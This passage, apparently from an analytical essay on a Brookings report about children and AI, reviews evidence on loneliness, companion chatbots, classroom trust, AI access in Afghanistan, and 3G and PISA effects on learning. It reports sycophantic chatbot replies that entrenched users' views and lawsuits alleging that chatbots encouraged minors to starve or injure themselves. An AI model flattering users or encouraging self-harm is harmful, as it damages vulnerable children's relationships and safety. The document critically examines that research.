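The survey results are equally consistent with loneliness leading some children to use AI and with AI use making them lonelier. Common Sense Media warns that a single survey can't decide between these explanations or rule out another cause. Age could be one such cause, because teenagers are more likely than younger children to use AI daily and may be lonelier for reasons unrelated to AI.

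Loneliness also began to grow before chatbots were common. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* reports that the share of Irish 13-year-olds with three or fewer close friends rose from 41% to 53% over a decade. The article argues that people turn to AI companions because they are lonely, which would explain at least part of the link between companion use and loneliness even if AI did no harm. A lonely child may still become lonelier if the chatbot keeps her from looking for friends. Researchers would have to follow the same children over time to find out whether this happens.

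Chatbots also matter much more to a small group of children than the averages suggest. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% would discuss their feelings with a chatbot before anyone else, compared with 3% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. The figure was 16% among those who rated their happiness at 6 or below. In an October 2026 story, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, Chatterjee likewise reports that how children use chatbots is tied to their mental health. This is another correlation, but it suggests that researchers should ask what children use AI for as well as how often.

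### Experiments on companions and flattery

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran two studies of adults who used ChatGPT. According to Brookings, only a small subset of users formed emotional connections with ChatGPT, but they were often its heaviest users. Users who had the most emotionally expressive conversations were lonelier, but the researchers couldn't tell which came first. At the end of one study, which lasted four weeks, women were slightly less likely than men to socialise with other people. Without a comparison with similar people who didn't use it, this difference doesn't show that ChatGPT reduced anyone's social life.

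Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues tested flattery more directly in 2025. In two experiments, about 1,600 adults considered conflicts with other people and received AI replies that were either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic replies made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated these replies more highly and trusted the AI more.

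These results closely fit the theory, which is about repairing relationships. They also suggest that companies might be slow to make chatbots less agreeable because users like the flattery. But the experiments measured what adults intended to do shortly afterwards, not whether they lost any social skill. Flattery might affect thirteen-year-olds more, because they have had fewer quarrels to learn from, or less, because they have to keep seeing their friends at school whatever the chatbot tells them.

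Researchers can't ethically expose children to a chatbot they expect to be harmful, so some pose as children instead. Stanford's Brainstorm Lab and Common Sense Media set up test accounts for imaginary 14-year-olds on three companion services, Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. With little prompting, the chatbots engaged in conversations that could harm a teenager's mental health. Such tests show how a chatbot responds when a user pushes it in a certain direction, but not how many real teenagers do so or how the conversations affect them.

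Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. In its June 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents, the American Psychological Association instead asked developers to build safeguards into chatbots that simulate human relationships, and warned that adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a chatbot tells them. Both organisations recommended precautions before anyone had measured the long-term effects on children.

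### Lawsuits over deaths and self-harm

The Brookings report cites a Florida mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters. Her 14-year-old son had formed an emotional attachment to one of these characters before he died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed.

Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), which reviews court records up to October 25, 2026, describes this as the only substantive ruling so far. By that date, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Character.AI settled with families, and those cases were dismissed in October 2026. The settlements did not decide whether the company was at fault.

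Character.AI went bankrupt the same month. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions the lawsuits over minors' deaths, but also the company's serious difficulty making money. The bankruptcy therefore isn't evidence that the claims were true.

Kentucky's attorney general is also suing Character.AI. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes newly unredacted parts of the complaint. The state alleges that in 2025, chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour in October 2026, but the company had added safety measures by then, so the test is weak evidence about the earlier conversations.

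OpenAI faces a growing number of lawsuits. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that the mother is Canadian and sued in a California state court. Moen also lists a suit by Florida against OpenAI and further suits by states on October 14, 2026. Courts have yet to decide any of these allegations.

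Complete chat records from a single case show what the chatbot told a young person in distress and whether it directed them to help. A company can learn from one such record that a safeguard has failed, much as investigators can find a design fault from one plane crash.

It is much harder to show from a single case that the chatbot caused a death, because suicide usually has several causes and nobody can observe what would have happened without the conversations. The evidence in these cases is what the chatbot wrote. The fact that a teenager used a companion is not enough, because 72% of American teenagers have done so. We would therefore expect about 72 in every 100 who die by suicide to have used one even if companions made no difference.

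Individual cases also can't show how common the harm is. A newspaper is unlikely to report that a chatbot persuaded a teenager to call a helpline, because there is no death and usually no lawsuit. To measure the overall effect on suicide, researchers would need to compare large numbers of similar young people who did and didn't confide in chatbots.

### Age limits

The minimum ages that companies set for their chatbots differ widely. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) lists OpenAI's minimum as 13 and Anthropic's as 18. Robb and Mann found that in mid-2025 Character.AI marketed its service to children as young as 13. Some other companion platforms claimed to be for adults only but relied on users to state their own age. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

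Children can get around a minimum age of 13 by typing a false date of birth. Common Sense Media found that 58% of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot, and that ChatGPT was by far the most used AI tool among all the children it surveyed. Some of these younger children may have broken no rule, because they used a parent's account or a service that allows children. Still, the figure suggests that a minimum age of 13 keeps few younger children away from chatbots.

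Reliable age checks might require a company to collect identity documents or scan faces, which would give it more sensitive data about children. Robb and Mann found that 24% of teenage companion users had already shared personal information such as their name, location or secrets. Character.AI's terms at the time gave the company permanent rights to use what users wrote.

### Trust between teachers and students

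Laird and colleagues surveyed 806 American teachers of grades 6 to 12, and 71% said that students' use of AI had given them the extra burden of working out whether work was the student's own. Teachers have reason to doubt, since about one teenager in six sometimes hands in an AI answer unchanged. Teachers who can't tell which students do this will also doubt students who did their own work.

Software that claims to detect AI writing can add to the problem. Imagine that a teacher checks 100 essays, of which AI wrote 20. Her detector flags 80% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

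AI essays flagged = 0.80 × 20 = 16

honest essays flagged = 0.05 × 80 = 4

One in five of the students she accuses is innocent, and she misses four students who used AI. Similar cases happen in real schools. In Laird and colleagues' survey, about one teacher in seven said that a student at their school had been accused of cheating with AI when the school couldn't prove it or later found that the student had done nothing wrong.

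Students have doubts about teachers as well. About half of students (49%) and parents (50%) agreed that a teacher who uses AI in class isn't really doing the job. When teachers use AI for marking, as 45% of those surveyed did, students may wonder whether anyone has read their work. Half of students also said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher, and 38% would rather ask AI than a teacher when they don't understand something.

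The feeling of distance was more common among students who reported many uses of AI at school (56%) than among those who reported few or none (46%). However, the same students gave both answers. A student who dislikes AI may notice it more in her lessons and also blame it more for a cold relationship with her teacher.

Unlike the stories Brookings collected, these results come from samples designed to represent the whole country. But they still measure opinions, and they have no comparison from before ChatGPT. The closest thing to experimental evidence is the Turkish trial of an AI assistant for teachers, which found that pupils lost motivation, but that isn't the same as losing trust.

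The Brookings report also raises the concern that children will trust AI more than people. In its slides, a parent worries that a son "might trust an AI platform more than me". But Robb and Mann found that 50% of teenagers distrusted information and advice from AI companions, while 27% trusted it somewhat and 23% quite a bit or completely. This highest level of trust was more common at ages 13 and 14 (27%) than at 15 to 17 (20%), which is a reason to pay more attention to younger children.

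### Support for shy and isolated children

The features that worry Brookings can also help. Teachers praised the privacy of chatbots, which lets a pupil who is afraid of looking stupid in class ask the same question five times. Outside school, 14% of the AI companion users in Robb and Mann's survey valued not being judged, and 12% said they could tell companions things they wouldn't tell friends or family.

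In the same survey, 39% of teenage users of companions said they had applied in real life social skills from those conversations. More girls than boys said this (45% and 34%), and the most common skill was starting a conversation. The theory of lost practice predicts the opposite, though teenagers may overestimate how much they learned, and 60% of users didn't use companions for practice at all.

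Children may tell a chatbot things they would otherwise tell nobody. *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that many young people ask chatbots for guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online, including sexual ones. Embarrassment can keep them from asking an adult. According to Common Sense Media, only 33% of children who had seen something unsuitable from a chatbot told a trusted adult.

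Good advice could make these conversations valuable. Of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support, rising to 48% among those who were often or sometimes lonely. Not every child who talks about their feelings needs a referral, so these figures don't show how often chatbots failed to refer children who needed it.

For a few people, the support may be vital. In a Stanford study cited by Brookings, 3% of young adults who used Replika credited it with temporarily halting their suicidal thoughts. Roytburg reports that the Brookings researchers heard AI described as an emotional lifeline for girls in Afghanistan. The Replika result is self-reported and has no comparison group, so we can't know how many users would have felt better anyway, and the same caution applies to reports of harm.

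The children who could benefit most from AI companions are often also the most at risk. A shy boy might use a chatbot to practice asking to join a game and then go and ask, but another might enjoy the practice so much that he never does. Robb and Mann recommend features that help teenagers talk to other people, such as conversation practice for those who are socially anxious. Just as researchers test learning by taking the AI tool away, they could judge a companion by whether the child later spends more time with other people and handles disagreements better.

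### School use and private use

Most of the evidence on AI companions is about private use. The lawsuits are about consumer products, and the surveys on loneliness cover all kinds of AI use. The evidence on trust between teachers and students is more directly about schools, because it comes from assignments and marking.

But the two settings overlap. Laird and colleagues found that 31% of students who had personal conversations with AI did so on a device, tool or software that their school provided. A school can therefore unintentionally give a child access to an AI companion.

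They also found that 32% of students who reported many uses of AI at their school said they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with AI, compared with 9% of those who reported few or none. Students who are keen on AI, or have friends who are, may notice it more at school and also use it more at home. That would explain the gap more simply than the idea that classroom use leads to such relationships, which the report's title may suggest by referring to schools' "embrace of AI".

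Schools are in a good position to notice when a child is in trouble, but only 11% of teachers had received training on how to respond if AI use seemed to be harming a student's well-being.

The risk at school also depends on the tool. A pupil using a general chatbot for a worksheet can start talking to it about her friends, which she can't do with software that only reads a chapter aloud.

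## Access, inequality and the record of earlier school technology

An AI tool can help every pupil in a class and still widen the gap between the strongest and the weakest. In Google's trial in Sierra Leone, pupils who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and those who started one below gained about 0.06. The distance between two such pupils would grow from 2 standard deviations to about 2.4, although neither is worse off:

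2 + 0.45 − 0.06 = 2.39

Whether AI narrows or widens gaps depends largely on what each child would have had without it.

### Lessons by WhatsApp for Afghan girls

Children who have no school stand to gain the most from AI. According to Piedmont Exedra, it could provide content to an estimated 250 million young people who don't reliably have it. The Brookings report gives the example of Afghanistan, where the Taliban bar girls from school after sixth grade. In a passage quoted by Michigan Public, the report describes a programme that uses AI to digitise the Afghan curriculum, create lessons from it and send them by WhatsApp in Dari, Pashto and English. Michigan Public's story doesn't name the programme, but it closely matches SOLAx, the online academy of the School of Leadership, Afghanistan (SOLA), a girls' boarding school that moved from Kabul to Rwanda in 2021.

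A SOLAx chatbot sends each lesson in small pieces, such as a short video, a recording or a document, followed by questions about it. Students can stop at any point, which matters because some have a phone or electricity only once a week or once a month, as SOLA's president explains in KabulNow's *Online Learning Cannot Replace Classrooms for Afghan Girls, Shabana Basij-Rasikh Says* (2026).

By August 2026, SOLAx had more than 40,000 learners, 85% of them in Afghanistan. UNESCO estimates that the ban has shut 2.4 million girls out of secondary school. Not every learner is one of these girls, since SOLA's *Our outcome is hope* (2024) reports that about a third were male and nearly 300 were over 50. If the share of women and girls has stayed the same, SOLAx reaches about one in a hundred of those the ban affects:

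40,000 × 0.85 × 0.67 ≈ 22,800

22,800 ÷ 2,400,000 ≈ 0.95%

The true share is lower because some of the 22,800 are women, not girls, but it is still far more than a boarding school could manage. In one recent year, SOLA admitted 53 girls and turned away almost 5,300.

SOLAx's *Our worldwide impact* reports that about 27,000 learners had completed 380,000 lessons, or about 14 each. They had also earned 2,100 certificates, so at most about one learner in 13 had earned one. In autumn 2024, the average was between seven and eight lessons. The rise is encouraging, though early joiners have since had more time to study.

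These totals measure use, not learning. To measure learning without refusing anyone a place, SOLAx could let a random half of new applicants start a course immediately and the rest two months later, and give both groups the same test just before the second group starts.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from AI. SOLAx co-founder Mati Amin said in Fast Forward's *Shabana Basij-Rasikh and Mati Amin Believe AI Can Help Restore the Right* (2025) that AI helps the team digitise the curriculum and distribute the lessons, while Afghan educators check the content. The team was still planning an AI tutor to give students personal help. Girls could have watched the videos and answered set questions without generative AI, although the team might have needed longer to produce the course.

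*Safe and Effective AI for Learning*, a conference abstract, describes a WhatsApp chatbot that tutors students in Afghanistan directly. Its developer, Lapis, also offers educational television and radio programmes. To limit cognitive offloading, the chatbot takes students through problems step by step and waits for a relevant reply before continuing. Lapis tracks how often students return and how long they talk, and runs surveys and focus groups, but the abstract reports no test of what students learned. Lapis also tries to keep the chatbot away from religion, politics and history unless they are part of the curriculum, because a careless conversation could put a girl in danger.

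We also don't know what these girls would otherwise be doing. Some study in secret classes or with a determined local teacher, and the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation, says nobody counts how many have found a way to continue. Online lessons are easy to cut off. Basij-Rasikh (2025) recalls in *Anniversaries dark and light* that a two-day disruption in September showed the Taliban could take the whole country offline. She told KabulNow that online education "should never replace in-person learning".

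The case for access to AI is strong for a girl who has no teacher and no homework. She can't use a chatbot to avoid schoolwork, so Brookings' main worry hardly applies to her. But we can learn little from her situation about whether a school that already has teachers should buy AI.

### Disabled pupils and second-language learners

The evidence on disabled pupils is mostly accounts from teachers and Winthrop. An account may be enough for some aids. If a child who could not speak in class can now do so with a synthetic voice, the benefit is obvious without a trial.

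Software that reads aloud to a dyslexic pupil is harder to judge. In a history lesson, a fair test would let him use the software, because the aim is for him to learn history. A separate reading test without it would show whether he was also losing practice at reading. Researchers would need to compare new AI products with the text-to-speech programs that schools had before ChatGPT, because only the improvement over those programs can be credited to generative AI.

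The Nigerian trial of English practice provides some experimental evidence on second-language learners, but it didn't test the simplified texts that teachers recommended to Brookings. Researchers would have to test both subjects to find out whether pupils who read a simplified science chapter learn more science but less English.

### Whether schools must pay for accuracy

Winthrop told Michigan Public that richer schools can afford more advanced and accurate AI models, and that, for the first time in the history of educational technology, schools "will have to pay more for more accurate information". That historical claim is doubtful, because schools have long paid for up-to-date textbooks and encyclopedias. But AI does differ from search engines, which show rich and poor schools much the same pages for free.

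Neither the story nor Brookings' slides, which list an "AI accuracy divide", compare free and paid tools on the questions that pupils ask. Without such a comparison, we can't say how large the divide is in late 2026. A paid model could remain the more accurate one while the difference stopped mattering much. Suppose that a pupil asks 20 questions a week, and that both models improve:

| | Free model | Paid model | Extra errors a week with the free model |
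|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 90% correct | 95% correct | 1 |
| Later | 98% correct | 99% correct | 0.2 |

The free model makes twice as many errors in both rows, but the pupil who relies on it now gets only one extra error every five weeks. The gap would matter more for difficult questions, or for a pupil who believes everything the chatbot tells her.

A tool also needs more than accuracy to be good for learning. A more accurate version of GPT Base, the answer-giving chatbot in the Turkish trial, would have made it even easier to copy correct answers. Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results* reports stronger results from tools made for education than from general chatbots. A poor school might therefore gain more from a well-designed tool than from a subscription to the most advanced model.

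For many children, language is a bigger obstacle than price. A family in Kabul could pay for an advanced model and still get poor answers in Pashto. Lapis found several models that could work in Dari and Pashto, but only two gave meaningful answers with an acceptably low rate of hallucination (false statements presented as fact). Until recently, it wasn't clear that any model would be good enough.

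Lapis then chose between the two mainly on cost, so the better-value model was good enough for its purposes. Lapis also improved the answers with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages, here from about 15 million words of curriculum material in Dari and Pashto, and gives them to the model along with the student's question. Accuracy in a less-used language therefore depends partly on whether someone has collected good texts, and a school can't make up for missing texts by buying a more expensive subscription.

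So Winthrop's claim is plausible as a ranking of models, but it isn't established as a general rule for schools. Equal spending also wouldn't guarantee equal treatment. In one of its slides, Brookings imagines asking a chatbot for feedback on an essay by a seventh-grader who listens to rap, and then on an essay by one who listens to classical music. If the essay is the same but the feedback differs, the pupils are getting unequal treatment, even if their schools paid the same amount.

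### How 3G affected test scores

Brookings also warns that spreading a technology widely can lower achievement. Its example is 3G, the mobile network that brought fast internet to phones. In *3G Internet and Human Capital Development*, Jain and Stemper (2023) studied 3G's effect on 2.5 million students in 82 countries between 2000 and 2018. They used scores from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science.

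Simply comparing students with and without smartphones would have been misleading, because richer families are more likely to buy phones and their children tend to do better at school anyway. In the PISA data, students with smartphones score higher than those without, but students who spend more hours online score lower.

Jain and Stemper instead used the fact that 3G reached some places earlier than others. PISA records whether a school is in a village, a town, a city or a large city, but not its exact location. So for each type of place in each country, they calculated the share of people with 3G coverage before each test.

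Imagine a country in which cities get 3G several years before villages. Between two rounds of PISA, the average score in cities falls from 500 to 498, while in villages, still without 3G, it rises from 470 to 473:

change in cities = 498 − 500 = −2

change in villages = 473 − 470 = +3

estimated effect of 3G = −2 − 3 = −5

Jain and Stemper used the villages to estimate what would have happened in the cities without 3G, a method economists call difference-in-differences. City students' higher starting scores don't distort the result, and neither would a new national curriculum that affected both places equally. They also adjusted for worldwide changes in cities and in villages, in case city schools everywhere were improving or declining for other reasons.

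The method can still fail if something else happened in one country's cities just as 3G arrived, such as a loss of good teachers. The researchers checked for this. Scores had not begun to diverge before 3G arrived, and coverage had no apparent effect on things it shouldn't change, such as parents' education. The researchers also randomly assigned places the 3G histories of other places, and only 2 of the 600 results this produced showed a larger fall than the real ones. Coincidence is therefore unlikely, though no check can rule it out.

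Going from no coverage to full coverage lowered scores by these amounts:

| Subject | Fall in standard deviations | Fall in PISA points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 7 |
| Reading | 0.05 | 5 |
| Science | 0.04 | 4 |

The science result is only marginally significant. Jain and Stemper describe the losses as about a quarter of a year of learning. That is a middle estimate, because other research puts a year's progress at 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations:

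smallest loss = 0.04 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.13 years

largest loss = 0.07 ÷ 0.2 = 0.35 years

The lowest-scoring students lost the most in mathematics and reading, while the effect on the highest-scoring students was small and not statistically significant. The losses came from exposure to 3G between the ages of 13 and 15, and earlier exposure had little effect. Losses also appeared larger among children of less educated parents, so 3G probably widened gaps within countries.

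The losses seem to have been concentrated outside the richest countries, and the estimated effect in high-income countries was close to zero. Brookings doesn't mention this in its summary, although it matters to anyone who cites the study in a debate about American or British schools. Jain and Stemper also note that an earlier study of Brazil found no significant effect of 3G on public-school scores, but that study used municipal averages, which are less detailed.

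### How far the warning applies to AI

Students with 3G spent about five more hours a week online, four of them outside school. They were 17 percentage points more likely to use social media every day, and they felt less that they belonged at school. Their use of 3G resembles wide use of AI in that teenagers were using a general technology on their own devices with little supervision. The study also captures effects on students who don't use the technology, which most trials of AI tutors miss. A student without a phone may find it harder to make friends if everyone's friends are online, much as a student who avoids AI may feel pressure from classmates who use it.

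But 3G seems to have harmed learning mainly through distraction. Students spent about 20 minutes more on homework each week and still learned less. A chatbot can do the homework itself, but it can also explain a maths problem to a student who is stuck, which social media rarely does. AI could therefore do more or less harm than 3G, and the 0.07 figure should not be read as a forecast of its effect.

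Other school technology has a mixed record. Jain and Stemper cite some studies in which home computers and laptops had no effect on learning or harmed it, and others in which remedial programmes and computer-assisted lessons helped. *Dynamic Impacts of School-Based Internet Access on Student Learning* finds that internet access at Peruvian primary schools raised second-graders' scores modestly at first, and that later groups of second-graders gained more. The contrast with 3G fits Brookings' preference for narrow use. The growing gains in Peru are also a reason not to judge AI in schools only on its first few years, because schools may get better at using it.

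Researchers can't easily repeat the 3G study for chatbots, because ChatGPT became available in most countries at the same time. They need some other difference in exposure. Rismanchian and colleagues, for example, compared maths problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot with problems that were hard to paste.

### PISA 2025 on devices and AI

The latest PISA survey included new questions about AI. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, which the OECD published in September 2026, reports that 46% of students in OECD member countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

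The relationship between AI use and test scores depends on how students are asked about their use. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the results, reports that in most countries, students who don't use chatbots for specific schoolwork tasks do better in science than those who do. But when students are asked about using AI more generally to help them learn, weekly users score about the same as non-users. The OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use reading skills and learning* (2026) says that higher performers tend not to use AI, without mentioning this difference.

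Information Age's *Govt blames technology as student scores hit record low* reports that using AI for specific tasks was "found to contribute to" lower scores. PISA can't establish that AI use lowered scores, because students who struggle with reading have more reason to ask AI for a summary, and PISA has no earlier scores for the same students.

It found that schools that ban phones tend to have less digital distraction in science lessons, but in most countries their students score the same as others in science or lower. Bans may have little effect on scores, or schools may introduce them because they already have problems, so this correlation is weak evidence that less distraction makes students worse at science.

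On average across OECD countries, students whose schools lack digital resources score 13 points lower in science than other students. Among students and schools with similar social backgrounds, the difference is only 2 points. Most of the gap is therefore associated with poverty rather than the missing equipment, so buying more devices would probably not close it.

The gap between rich and poor students can also narrow without anyone doing better. Reading scores in OECD countries fell by 25 points between 2018 and 2025, and the OECD's education director, Andreas Schleicher, writes in his foreword to the results that scores fell most among students from wealthy families. The decline began before the pandemic, and so before ChatGPT. Schleicher suspects that less reading for pleasure and more skimming on screens are partly responsible, but he says the OECD can't be sure.

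The OECD (2026) recommends using AI and digital tools in moderation and "for clearly defined purposes", which is close to Brookings' advice. Students who make moderate use of devices for learning at school score higher in science than those who don't use them or use them very heavily. This is also a correlation, and well-run schools may be more likely to limit screen time.

PISA also points to a divide that free access to AI wouldn't remove. Students who often use AI for learning and have been taught at school to judge its answers score slightly higher in science than students who rarely or never use it. Children from better-off families report such teaching more often. If the teaching causes the higher scores, AI could widen the gap between richer and poorer students even when they all have the same chatbot. Researchers could test this by offering the lessons to randomly chosen poorer schools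 and comparing their students' later work with that of students in the other poorer schools.

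## What the report recommends and how schools and governments have responded

Brookings objects to wide use of AI but did not ask schools to ban it. It wants to change how children use AI, what companies build for them and what schools ask them to do. Brookings takes a similar position on phones in its March 2026 recommendation brief. It favours limiting them throughout the school day but would let teachers use them for lessons in schools that have no science lab or other technology.

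The brief also advises teachers on "titrating AI use". Chemists titrate by adding one liquid to another drop by drop until they get the result they want. A teacher who titrates AI adds it to the parts of an assignment where it helps, and leaves it out of the parts that pupils need to practise. Imagine a class of fourteen-year-olds writing about whether their town should close its main street to cars:

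| Step | AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read two articles and list the evidence on each side | No | Pupils need practice in judging evidence |
| Write down a claim and three reasons | No | Building an argument is the point of the assignment |
| Ask a chatbot for the two strongest objections | Yes | Pupils now have an argument of their own to defend |
| Write the essay in class and answer one objection | No | The teacher can see what each pupil writes alone |
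| Check spelling and grammar | Yes | This assignment doesn't teach spelling |
| Explain the argument to a classmate | No | Pupils find out whether they understand it |

The right amount of AI also depends on the pupil. A girl who has just arrived in the country might use it to simplify the two articles, because otherwise she might never get to the argument. The teacher therefore has to know what each pupil can already do, which is difficult in a class of thirty.

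### The twelve recommendations

The recommendations under Prosper concern teaching and learning, those under Prepare concern knowledge and planning, and those under Protect concern safety and well-being. The examples below come from the March brief:

| | Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosper** | 1. Change what students do in school | Hold debates in which students switch sides midway |
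| | 2. Design AI tools with teachers, students and parents | Set up hubs where teachers and developers work together |
| | 3. Use AI tools that "teach, not tell" | Make students reflect before the software helps |
| | 4. Study children's development in an AI world | Look for harms before habits and products become fixed |
| **Prepare** | 5. Teach AI literacy | Train students to run short sessions for their peers |
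| | 6. Prepare teachers | Have students test whether a draft assignment tempts them to use AI |
| | 7. Set out a clear vision for ethical use | Write a policy in which human thinking comes first and last |
| | 8. Find new ways to pay for access | Make internet providers give schools a discount, as South Africa does |
| **Protect** | 9. Make platforms less dependent on engagement | Judge products by their usefulness, not by time spent on them |
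| | 10. Regulate educational AI | Make companies legally responsible for preventing foreseeable harm |
| | 11. Buy technology that protects students | Require the strictest privacy settings by default |
| | 12. Help families manage AI at home | Agree on a plan for limiting screen time |

The list fitzyhistory took from the January report has different titles for the last four recommendations, such as "Model Healthy Technology Use in Homes and Schools". The March titles are more specific because they mention regulation and purchasing.

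The seventh recommendation could have the unwanted effect of increasing AI use. Brookings cites studies in which teachers and students were more likely to use AI if their school or university had a policy on it. Perhaps schools that are keen on AI are quicker to write policies. But a policy that does encourage use will reduce the risks only if it also moves students from wide use to narrow use.

### Changing assignments

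Brookings puts changes to schoolwork first because it blames many of AI's harms on old ways of teaching. It wants teachers to combine three approaches. AI-aware teaching means planning as if students have chatbots. AI-assisted work uses the software for a purpose, such as getting feedback on a draft. AI-resistant work depends on things a chatbot can't do for a student, such as discussing a problem with classmates.

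The brief also suggests that students record when AI made them think harder and when it did the thinking for them. Their school could use these records to revise its rules, though students may misjudge how much they learned.

AI-resistant work often takes more of a teacher's time. Suppose that a teacher has 120 students and questions each of them for five minutes about an essay:

120 × 5 minutes = 600 minutes = 10 hours

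Teachers in Estonia's national AI programme reported saving an average of 1.8 hours a week on administrative tasks. At that rate, a teacher would need between five and six weeks to save enough time for one round of questions. A school could hold a round a few times a year, but not for every piece of homework.

### Tools that teach

A typical chatbot answers a request in full, which Brookings says makes students passive. The brief describes four ways to design software for children differently:

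- An "antagonistic" chatbot challenges the student. It might attack the weakest reason in her essay, where a sycophantic one would praise it.
- Progressive disclosure means giving a little information at first and more as the student advances or asks for it.
- Explainable AI shows its steps. For 15 + 27, it would show that 15 + 20 = 35 and 35 + 7 = 42.
- A cognitive forcing function makes the student stop and think before she gets help. A writing tutor might ask her to find three things to improve in her essay before it comments.

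The arithmetic example teaches a method but also gives the answer, so the pupil can copy 42 and ignore the rest. The trials give mixed support to the general idea. Hints prevented harm in Turkey, but withholding answers or delaying access to a chatbot did not reliably help students learn more.

Winthrop's objection to study modes also applies to these designs, because students can always switch to an ordinary chatbot. They have less reason to switch if their grades are based on what they can do alone, so this recommendation depends on the first one.

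### Paying for usefulness

Companies that make money from attention benefit when children spend more time on their products, whether or not that time is good for the children. The brief cites an estimate that social media companies earned $11 billion in 2022 from advertising to under-18s. It warns that investors also judge AI companions and educational software by how much time users spend on them.

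One company leader told the researchers about adding AI to a product that teachers used to write administrative reports. The AI nearly halved the time they needed, but the company's board complained that engagement had fallen. When engagement is measured as time on the platform, saving teachers time lowers it.

Brookings asks investors and funders to measure usefulness instead of time spent. For an AI tutor, this could mean testing what pupils can do afterwards without it. But time spent is cheap to measure and known immediately, while a good test of learning costs money and may take months. Investors in companion apps also have little reason to change if lonely users are profitable. Brookings' proposals for regulation are more likely to affect these companies, because regulation doesn't depend on goodwill.

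### Purchasing and regulation

A large school system can influence companies by refusing to buy unsafe products. The brief's main list of purchasing criteria includes strict privacy settings by default, strong encryption, limits on the data a company collects, and the school's right to keep and delete its own data. Chatbots should also have safety features, such as alerts when a teenager seems to be in acute distress.

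These criteria protect children's data and safety, but they don't require a product to improve learning. The answer-giving chatbot in the Turkish trial could have met all of them and still left students with lower test scores. Some of the certificates and checklists that Brookings recommends do cover evidence of effectiveness. One of the checklists comes from Imagine Learning, which sells software to schools, so it isn't independent advice.

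The brief's most practical suggestion is that districts list every digital tool they use and find out what student data each company collects, stores and shares. This is a "no-regret" action, meaning it is worth taking however AI turns out. Utah carried out a similar audit before it restricted students' AI use. Half of the tools did not comply with the state's agreements on student data, according to Winthrop's September commentary for Brookings.

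For governments, Brookings offers several kinds of regulation:

- The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, bans eight practices, including harmful manipulation, and requires checks on high-risk systems.
- A government could have independent auditors test educational AI against minimum standards, and stop schools from spending public money on products that had not passed.
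- A "duty of care" law makes a company take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to children. Brookings cites a Vermont law against designs that lead to compulsive use or predictable emotional harm.

A law that gives companies a duty of care applies to children's use of AI at home, which school purchasing rules don't cover. But it applies only to harm a company could have foreseen, and companies can dispute that a harm was foreseeable when there is little long-term research. Better research would make such a law easier to enforce.

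Brookings also suggests examining whether general chatbots and companions should go through something like drug trials, with public labels for proven harms. Unlike a medicine, a chatbot can change the week after its trial, so regulators would have to decide which changes require a new test.

### Dutch design labs and Chinese lessons

Teachers told the researchers that "AI is being done to us, not with us." The brief presents the Netherlands' National Education Lab AI (NOLAI), based at Radboud University, as a remedy. Schools and researchers there develop AI tools with educational technology companies, try them in classrooms and evaluate them. The Dutch government is funding the lab for ten years, until 2032, so the lab does not have to produce something to sell quickly.

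The process starts with a problem that teachers have identified. One Dutch project looks for primary school pupils who may struggle with handwriting, so that teachers can help them early. The software doesn't do any of the child's work, which avoids the main risk Brookings describes. It could still miss some children or worry other children's parents unnecessarily, so it needs testing too. The brief says the lab will share its findings but reports no effects on learning so far.

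Brookings' other example of a design hub is less convincing. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic pledged $23 million to the American Federation of Teachers, a union, for an academy that trains teachers to use AI. Teachers can give the companies feedback, and the academy covers tools from several companies. But its main activity is training, and its funders benefit if more teachers use AI. Brookings also warns in the brief that such partnerships must not become a way to win customers.

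China has made AI literacy compulsory. Its government requires at least eight hours of AI education a year from the age of six, which is not much when spread over a school year of, say, 40 weeks:

8 × 60 ÷ 40 = 12 minutes a week

Under China's requirement, younger children learn what AI is, and older ones use it to make things and solve problems. A six-year-old could spend the required eight hours discussing how a machine recognises a cat without ever using a chatbot, so a country can teach every child about AI and still keep chatbots away from the youngest. The brief describes the requirement but not what pupils have learned from it.

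Estonia also has national guidelines on AI literacy. Its AI Leap programme, which began in 2025, gave older students an adapted version of ChatGPT. The programme also includes teacher training and lessons about AI.

### Who should do what

According to the National Education Policy Center's summary of his review, Penuel found that the report doesn't make clear who should implement its recommendations and gives decision makers little help in choosing between options or judging whether they work.

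The March brief partly specifies who should act. It lists eight groups, including governments, technology companies, families and students, and marks which should lead each recommendation and which should support it. Seven recommendations have one leader and five have two. But the term "education systems" could mean a school, a district or a national ministry, and Brookings says the roles may vary by country.

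The brief does much less to help anyone choose among its recommendations. It divides the twelve recommendations into 44 "key actions" and encourages everyone to pick at least one recommendation, preferably several. Suppose a district can afford either a year of teacher training or a new set of exams. The brief doesn't compare their costs, rank them by importance or show which has better evidence. Brookings' separate proposal for adopting AI tools in stages is closer to what Penuel wanted, because it sets deadlines and requires a tool to meet targets before more students use it.

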